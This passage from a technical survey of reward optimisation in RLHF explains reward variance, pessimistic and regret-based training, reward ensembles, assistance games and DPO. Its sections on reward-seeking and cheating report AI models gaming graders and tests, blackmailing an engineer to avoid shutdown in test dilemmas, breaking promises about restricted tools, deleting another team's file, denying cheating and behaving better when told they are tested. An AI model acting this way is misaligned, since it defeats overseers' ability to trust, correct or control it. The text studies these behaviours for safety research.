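The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Let $p(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)}/Z(x)$ be the distribution that matches people's preferences, where $Z(x)$ is now the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ over all responses. Substituting $r=\log p+\log Z$ turns the objective into $\log Z(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which is highest when $\pi=p$. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty of this general form works, except those that add terms with no effect on the best policy.

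However, this objective is the same as the usual one with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that assigns equal probability to every string of tokens, and most strings are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the text had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.) They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text that is plausible under the reference policy and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

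To test this version, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model, so both matched the preferences more closely. But the Llama model's average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, and its output became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method based on rewarding entropy.

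A policy can match people's preferences between individual texts and still misrepresent how their opinions are divided. Suppose there are ten ways to word opinion A and only one way to word opinion B, and people prefer each wording of A to B by 70 to 30. A policy that matches all these preferences gives some version of A 96% of the time.

Sharpening is a fault only if the developer wants to preserve the 30%. If A is the right answer to a maths problem and the 30% made a mistake, the model should always give A. Xiao and colleagues exclude questions with a single correct answer from their goal. Even when the split comes from real disagreement among annotators, always giving A may maximise average reward. If it does, the optimiser is working correctly, and a developer who wants to preserve the 30% needs a different objective.

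### A reward that teaches slowly

Training can also make little progress towards the policy that a correct reward favours. As the KL penalty weakens, the average reward of the policy that exactly solves the penalised objective rises at a rate equal to the variance of its reward. If nearly everything the model writes scores about the same, the variance is low and the average hardly rises.

Training by small steps has a similar difficulty. Suppose each response $y$ has its own adjustable weight $\theta_y$, and the policy produces responses in proportion to $e^{\theta_y}$. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward $J$ is

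$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big).$$

Each part of the gradient is a response's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. This product is small for a common response that scores close to the average, and for a rare response however good it is. So if all the common responses score about the same, every part of the gradient is small.

Even when the reward is right, training may take too long to reach the optimal policy if the starting policy rarely writes good summaries. Suppose there are only two possible summaries, one scoring 1 and the other 0. A policy that starts by writing the better one 0.1% of the time takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would write the better summary 96% of the time, even for the policy that starts at 0.1%.

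*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model has low variance under the initial policy, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate, because accuracy depends on whether it ranks responses correctly, while variance depends on the gaps between their scores and how often the policy produces each one. The next table gives an example with two reward models.

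| | Excellent response | Fair response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.1% | 30% | 69.9% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Accurate reward model | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Flawed reward model | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.001. The flawed model gets one pair wrong and has a variance of 0.21. At the start of optimisation, the true reward rises about 70 times as fast with the flawed model, because that model gives very different scores to the two responses that the policy often writes. With enough optimisation, the accurate model produces the better result, since it leads the policy to the excellent response and the flawed one leads it to the fair response. A developer with a limited computing budget might still do better with the flawed model.

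Low variance may also be why Christiano and colleagues' agent learned so little from the real score in the racing game Enduro.

The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* argues that the best reward model depends on the policy. This is a problem for benchmarks that rate reward models by accuracy alone. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) calls a broader version of this problem objective mismatch. Developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the score, and judge the final model by other tests, so success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

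If the scores are merely bunched together, the developer can multiply them by a constant. Scaling helps much less when good responses are rare, because the policy learns only from responses it writes. In that case, it is better to start from a stronger policy, which is one reason supervised fine-tuning comes first.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A policy can score perfectly in training and still have learned something the developer didn't intend. The training objective is an average over a set of prompts $D$:

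$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Even a perfect reward gives the same score to two policies that behave identically on every prompt in $D$, however much they differ on other prompts. Which one training produces depends on where it started and on which patterns the network learns most easily.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the classic example is a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct in every level, and only moving the coin would have revealed the mistake.

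Adding varied levels helps, but a few may not be enough. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a hundred, an agent that always runs right can still collect 99% of the reward, so there is little training signal to correct it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do what it believes is rewarded by the grader, which is whatever process assigns the reward, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. The paper calls the second reward-seeking. When the grader is right, both produce the same behaviour, so a correct reward doesn't discourage reward-seeking. When the grader makes mistakes, training favours reward-seeking.

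In one evaluation, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, while stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this tendency to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research instead measured it by changing what the model believed about the grader.

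They trained two copies of the same model on made-up articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy read the reverse. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

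$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader wants comprehensions})-\text{rate}(\text{grader wants for-loops}),$$

where each rate is how often that copy used comprehensions rather than for-loops. If the copies used comprehensions 90% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 points.

Setting the grader's preferences against another authority's rules out some innocent explanations for a model's behaviour. If the model had read only that graders like comprehensions, it might use more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or because it had just read so much about them.

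Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints, or saved copies, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities but not safety. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When two other authorities conflicted in the test, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The late checkpoint's belief about whether graders reward honesty or finishing the task strongly affected whether it kept its promise. The early checkpoint's belief affected its behaviour much less.

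The researchers checked the measurement on models with known tendencies. The grader gap of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model rose from 33 points to 86 after separate training taught it to cheat. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the test correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

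This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking and that the measure detects it. It doesn't show how much reward-seeking would arise with a perfect reward, because some of o3's training tasks may have rewarded mistakes. The checkpoints also come from one run and had no safety training, so released models may behave differently.

A deliberately flawed reward can make matters worse. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on many tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, which is a familiar result of a wrong reward, but its misbehaviour also spread beyond those tasks.

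### Training on cases like the test

Safety training can have the same weakness as the coin game if its examples are too narrow. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to the relevant safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats. In the tests, the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think it fell back on patterns from its initial training data, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved much more in one version of the test when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

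The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them and first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. The next table shows how this and later attempts changed Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
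|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every response in the first dataset showed the right behaviour, but the improvement was small. Responses that explained why the behaviour was right worked far better. Even so, training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes the test less able to detect a remaining problem.

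The advice data were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. They still gave about the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them had the best overall score in an automated audit. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

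These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't directly test optimising a reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chat tasks used in reinforcement learning. The model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. The results suggest that varied training works better than more training on the test. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

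Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report more encouraging evidence about reinforcement learning itself in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover. The gains persisted when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour. Narrow learning is therefore a risk of reward training but isn't inevitable. However, a model that had learned to recognise and satisfy graders could also do well on many benchmarks, so broad improvement doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

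### What low cheating rates measure

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some of the newest models rarely cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat during ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

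OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The differences are too large to dismiss, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But the models differ in more than age, so the figures don't isolate the effect of newer training methods.

The score also measures what agents do, not why. An agent that avoids cheating because it believes graders penalise cheating would score as well as one that avoids it for the user's sake. But the first agent would lose that reason if it believed nobody was checking.

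In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tried to test this informally by giving two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, which supports Gray Swan's general finding, but its behaviour depended far more on whether it was told about the test.

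peralice calls the work tentative, and it used a single task for this comparison. The added line may also have told the model something useful about what the user wanted, in which case cheating less was a sensible response to the instructions. Contrastive tests like those of Højmark and colleagues would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Cheating rates also vary with the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

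Working in a team can change an agent's behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On the next problem, where agents had no teammate's work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence about what they will do together, so a developer who plans to use agents in teams needs to test them in teams.

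## Using uncertainty about the reward during training

Tests like these find bad behaviour after training has produced it. A developer can also try to prevent some of it by accounting during training for how reliable each score is. The standard pipeline instead fits the one reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, then trains the policy as if that function were exact. A score based on ten comparisons therefore counts as much as one based on a thousand.

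Averaging over all the plausible rewards changes less than one might expect. A policy's average reward is linear in the reward function, so if the data leave a probability distribution over reward functions $r$, with mean $\bar r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$. Maximising the left side gives the same policy as training on the single function $\bar r$, and the KL penalty makes no difference because it does not depend on $r$. The mean can still be a better target than the best fit, since a sensible prior pulls poorly supported scores back towards ordinary values. Beyond that, uncertainty matters only if the developer cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about gaining from good ones, or if the system can find out more before it acts.

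### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The cautious option is pessimism: choose the policy whose lowest reward, among all the reward functions consistent with the data, is as high as possible. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this rule for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\Theta$ the set of weights that the comparisons leave plausible, $\phi_\pi$ the average features of the policy's responses and $v$ the features of some baseline response. The rule is

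$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi-v).$$

When $\Theta$ is the usual confidence region around the fitted weights, the inner minimum is the estimated advantage over the baseline minus a multiple of that estimate's standard error. The standard error is large where coverage is poor.

The earlier dataset is a good test. It has 990 comparisons about including the poster's question and 10 about inventing a detail. Suppose that, by bad luck, six of those 10 labels favour the invented detail. The baseline is an accurate summary that leaves out the question, and the last column subtracts 1.96 standard errors.

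| Summary | True advantage | Fitted advantage | Standard error | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the question | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Adds the question and an invented detail | 0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | −0.02 |

Ordinary training prefers the summary with the invention. The pessimistic rule prefers the accurate one, even though it uses the same labels.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can persist however much data there is. In a problem with only four possible responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons $n$ above one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall in the same problem shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Extra data can fail to help if, for example, only one comparison ever concerns inventions, whatever the size of the dataset. Its label has a 30% chance of being wrong,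 and if it is, maximum likelihood gives invention the largest weight allowed. The pessimistic rule ignores a weight that rests on one label.

Their general guarantee shows what pessimism needs in return. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi_{\pi_{\text{best}}}-v\big)\Big\|,$$

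where $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ summarises which feature differences the comparisons included. The last factor involves only the best policy. The data can cover other responses badly, because the rule avoids them, but if nobody has compared responses like the best ones, pessimism will avoid those too. It protects against overrating the trained policy and does nothing about underrating the best one.

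The formula describes how the error shrinks but is no use for calculating it. If rewards range from −5 to 5, $1/\gamma$ is about 150. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in the features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The rule can't be used directly with neural networks, so Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the ordinary KL penalty. But that penalty treats every departure from the reference policy alike, whether or not the comparisons support it, and Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in gold reward.

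### Several reward models instead of one

A more direct approximation is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

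Suppose five reward models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first response ahead, 2 to 1.5, because of one model's high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.5 to 1. Ranking by the mean minus half the variance also puts the second ahead, 1.5 to 0.

The experiment copied the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues, with 25% of the labels reversed in some runs to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule overoptimised, while the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% or more with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed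 a penalty twenty times larger, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human comparisons and varied the pretraining, which Coste and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This similar accuracy hid a lot of uncertainty, because two models with different pretraining picked a different winner from 16 responses more than half the time.

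Before combining the scores, the researchers had to deal with the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave free for each prompt. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, so the "worst case" depends only on that model. They added a small penalty during fitting that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. The baseline $v$ in Zhu and colleagues' rule serves a similar purpose.

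Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. In best-of-$n$ sampling of summaries, the chosen response beat the unoptimised policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. But the researchers found five faults that the ensembles did nothing to prevent. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors.

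Disagreement could not reveal these faults because the reward models did not disagree about them. Write each model's score as

$$r_i = r + b + e_i,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is an error of model $i$ alone. The difference between any two models' scores is $e_i-e_j$. The shared error cancels, so no statistic based on disagreement can depend on it. The labellers' taste for long answers is one such error, as in the earlier test with two reward models, and more data only makes the models agree more closely. Extrapolation can produce another: five straight lines fitted to the earlier summaries of 20 to 40 words would all overrate a 60-word one by about the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that optimisation pushes a policy towards just such places, far from the data, where the models may all be wrong in the same direction.

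*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about averaging independently trained reward models. As the number of models grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their average score approaches that of a policy trained on their expected score, $r+b$ in the notation above. The error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. If $b$ is zero, the limit is the ideal policy. Otherwise, adding models only brings the result closer to the wrong policy. Under strong optimisation, even the independent errors take more models to average out. With rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in the bound grows from about 7 at $\beta=1$ to about 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$. The real error may be far smaller, but it also grows as $\beta$ falls, because a small penalty magnifies small differences in score.

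### Regret instead of worst-case reward

Pessimism can also be too cautious, because a policy that guards against every plausible reward may give up improvements that are very probably real. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the problem comes from focusing on the lowest reward, and proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the reward of the policy one would have chosen knowing the true reward.

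For each prompt, the method allows the true rewards to differ from the learned ones by a total of at most $\delta$. Take summaries A, B and C with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let $\delta=2$.

| Policy | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 1 |
| C 75%, B 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Worst-case training picks the last policy, which does best if C is worthless but loses a lot if C is as good as it looks or better. Minimising regret picks the middle policy, which gives most of the probability to the summary with the highest score and the rest to B, the only close rival, as a hedge. As $\delta$ grows, lower-scoring responses also receive some probability, one at a time, and the policy gradually approaches an even spread over all responses.

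This depends on the learned reward ranking the responses roughly correctly. The paper proves that if the ranking is exactly right and only the gaps between rewards are wrong, the regret policy's average true reward is at least as high as the worst-case policy's.

Nobody can list all the responses to a real prompt, so the practical version works from samples. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that draws several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The current policy writes the group, the reward model scores it, and the program then adds a bonus to each score:

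$$\text{bonus}(y)=\delta\,q(y),\qquad q(y)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\delta\,\pi(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

The bonus is largest for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it concentrates on the top few. It is meant to stop training from abandoning responses that score nearly as well as the best too early. Because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny, the program rescales them within the group. The program also increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from its starting point, since the reward model's errors tend to grow with that distance. The GRPO update then runs as usual, and these steps add almost no computation.

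The paper tested this on a policy with half a billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The figures below are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with the growing $\delta$ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
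| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case training did worse than no protection at all, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. The ensembles also did worse than no protection, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues compared final gold rewards after a fixed amount of optimisation, whereas this table reports each method at its peak. A developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know when that peak occurs, so a cautious method that peaks lower but declines less could still be the better choice.

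The researchers also set the regret method's initial $\delta$ by comparing learned and gold rewards on a small sample, and tuned its other settings against a stronger reward model. A developer using people in place of the gold reward would have to pay for more human judgments to do the same. With all the methods, too much optimisation could still make the results worse.

### A prior over what makes a response good

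Another approach changes how the reward is fitted. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) suspect that ordinary reward models pick up accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality, because they combine thousands of features freely.

In their model, a language model takes the prompt and response and outputs a probability distribution over the non-negative strengths of a set of factors. A second distribution covers the factors' weights, which are also non-negative and are the same for all responses. The reward is the sum of each factor's strength times its weight. Under the prior, most strengths and weights are close to zero, so a factor gets a substantial weight only if the comparisons justify it. Fitting maximises the expected log-probability of people's choices, minus a penalty for moving the two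 distributions away from the prior.

They tested their reward model on pairs of answers in which the worse one is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for theirs, although they did nothing in training to correct for length. The prior mattered most when data were scarce. On one benchmark, their model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard one trained on 20,000.

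GPT‑4.1 judged a policy trained with PPO against a larger version better than the model it started from in 50% of comparisons, and worse in 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. This is evidence that the reward is usable, but the comparison is with the starting model. Beating a policy trained on an ordinary reward model would have been more informative about overoptimisation.

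The benefit seems to come mainly from the prior, which removes patterns that the data support only weakly, so a bias with strong support will remain. If labellers favour length, for example, thousands of comparisons will justify a length factor, and it will keep its weight.

### Finding out more before acting

All these methods take the data as given, but a system that can still gather information can do better than act cautiously. For example, an assistant might be 90% sure that a user wants a file deleted. Deleting it is worth 1 if the user does want that and −10 if not, an average of −0.1, so the assistant should leave the file alone if it has to decide now. If it asks first, it deletes the file only when the user agrees, which is worth 0.9 on average, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. A system that acted only on its best guess about what the user wants would delete the file.

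Keeping a distribution over rewards makes such calculations possible. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the idea to rewards that people write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, to be read in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If $w$ are the true weights and $\tilde w$ the written ones, they assume that

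$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ its features and $\beta$ the designer's skill. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a distribution over true ones.

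In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target along dirt paths and keep off the grass. The training environment contains no lava, so the true weight on lava drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about lava stays as wide as its prior. Comparisons leave the same ambiguity about events that never happened in training, but here the robot represents that ambiguity explicitly. In the test environment, a robot that took the written reward literally drove through lava, while one that planned cautiously over the whole distribution went round it. The caution was necessary because, if the prior treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad, the mean weight is zero and an agent that maximises average reward would also drive through.

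Assistance games extend this to people and systems that act together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows its parameters $\theta$. Both know the prior. The human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, since each does better when the robot knows more. After the human takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the robot updates its belief $b$ by

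$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta),$$

where $\pi_H$ describes how a human with goal $\theta$ would act. In RLHF the policy's score depends on what people approve of. Here it depends on $\theta$ itself, so within the game the robot gains nothing by fooling the human.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person has in mind. The reward rises by 1 for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by 1 for each mistake.

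PPO failed here because even a sensible guess about an unknown plan is often wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's actions lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next moves, and a tree search like the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go uses those predictions to look for actions that do well. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set.

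| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant had learned to infer what players wanted from their corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

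Laidlaw and colleagues hope to use the approach for language models, where they argue that rewarding one reply at a time discourages clarifying questions. But this application is still a proposal, and a good conversation is much harder to score than a house plan.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

The usual objection to using uncertainty about the reward is that a system can only be uncertain among the reward functions it considers. If the true one is not among them, evidence makes the system confident in a false one.

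The labellers in the earlier example favour length. The true reward of C is 0.5 above that of B, but B is longer, and only 38% of people choose C. Suppose a system assumes that labellers are unbiased and initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the gap is 0.5 or that it is −0.5. After a hundred votes, 38 for C and 62 for B, its odds are about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. It calculates that another question would be worthless, so it stops asking. The pessimistic rule would no longer protect anyone, because the set of plausible rewards now excludes the true one.

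Assistance games are particularly sensitive to errors in the assumed human policy $\pi_H$, because the robot's update depends on it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on everything the human might have done instead. When the player removed one block, the assistant inferred that the whole row was wrong. If it had assumed that people fix every mistake themselves, it would have inferred that the blocks the player left were correct.

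One response is to widen the set of hypotheses to include biased labellers. If labellers favour length by 1, a true gap of 0.5 predicts exactly the same votes as a gap of −0.5 with unbiased labellers. More of these votes can't change the odds between the two hypotheses, so the system correctly stays unsure. That uncertainty is also a reason to collect a different comparison. If people compare versions of B and C of equal length, 62% will choose C under one hypothesis and 38% under the other, so a hundred answers will probably be enough to tell which is right. This works only for biases that somebody thought to include, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out including them all, because any behaviour fits any reward when there are no restrictions on people's mistakes.

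The lava experiments suggest that developers do not have to name every danger in advance. In a harder version, the designer's features had no indicator for lava, so the robot reasoned from raw sensor readings. Where those readings were unfamiliar, it could not tell what the designer wanted, so it kept away. But the method still assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the readings. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops most restrictions on the space of true rewards, but still needs a prior over that space and a feasible way to update it.

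Better models of people help too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the most useful simulated humans combined imitation of real players with planning, and the resulting assistant worked with people it had not encountered before. This is good evidence that the approach works for building houses, where the designers knew what kinds of goal to expect, but it doesn't show what would happen with a player who wanted to build something else.

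Defenders can also point out that ordinary RLHF has the same weakness in a worse form, because using a single best guess amounts to giving every alternative a probability of zero. This seems right. The objection is still a reason not to let the system's own confidence decide when people get to check its work, but it doesn't justify going back to one score. For example, an assistant that must always ask before deleting a file will ask even when it is wrongly certain of the answer.

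## Training directly on comparisons without a separate reward model

Nearly every method so far first estimates a reward, or a range of possible rewards, and then trains a policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines these steps into one. It adjusts the policy until the policy's own probabilities predict which responses people chose, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. There would be little reason to keep the two steps separate if DPO always worked as well.

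### Solving for the reward

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the best policy for a known reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Anyone who knew the best policy could therefore work out the reward behind it, except for $Z(x)$, which is infeasible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels, which leaves

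$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The last step is to treat the policy as the unknown and look for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. That means minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

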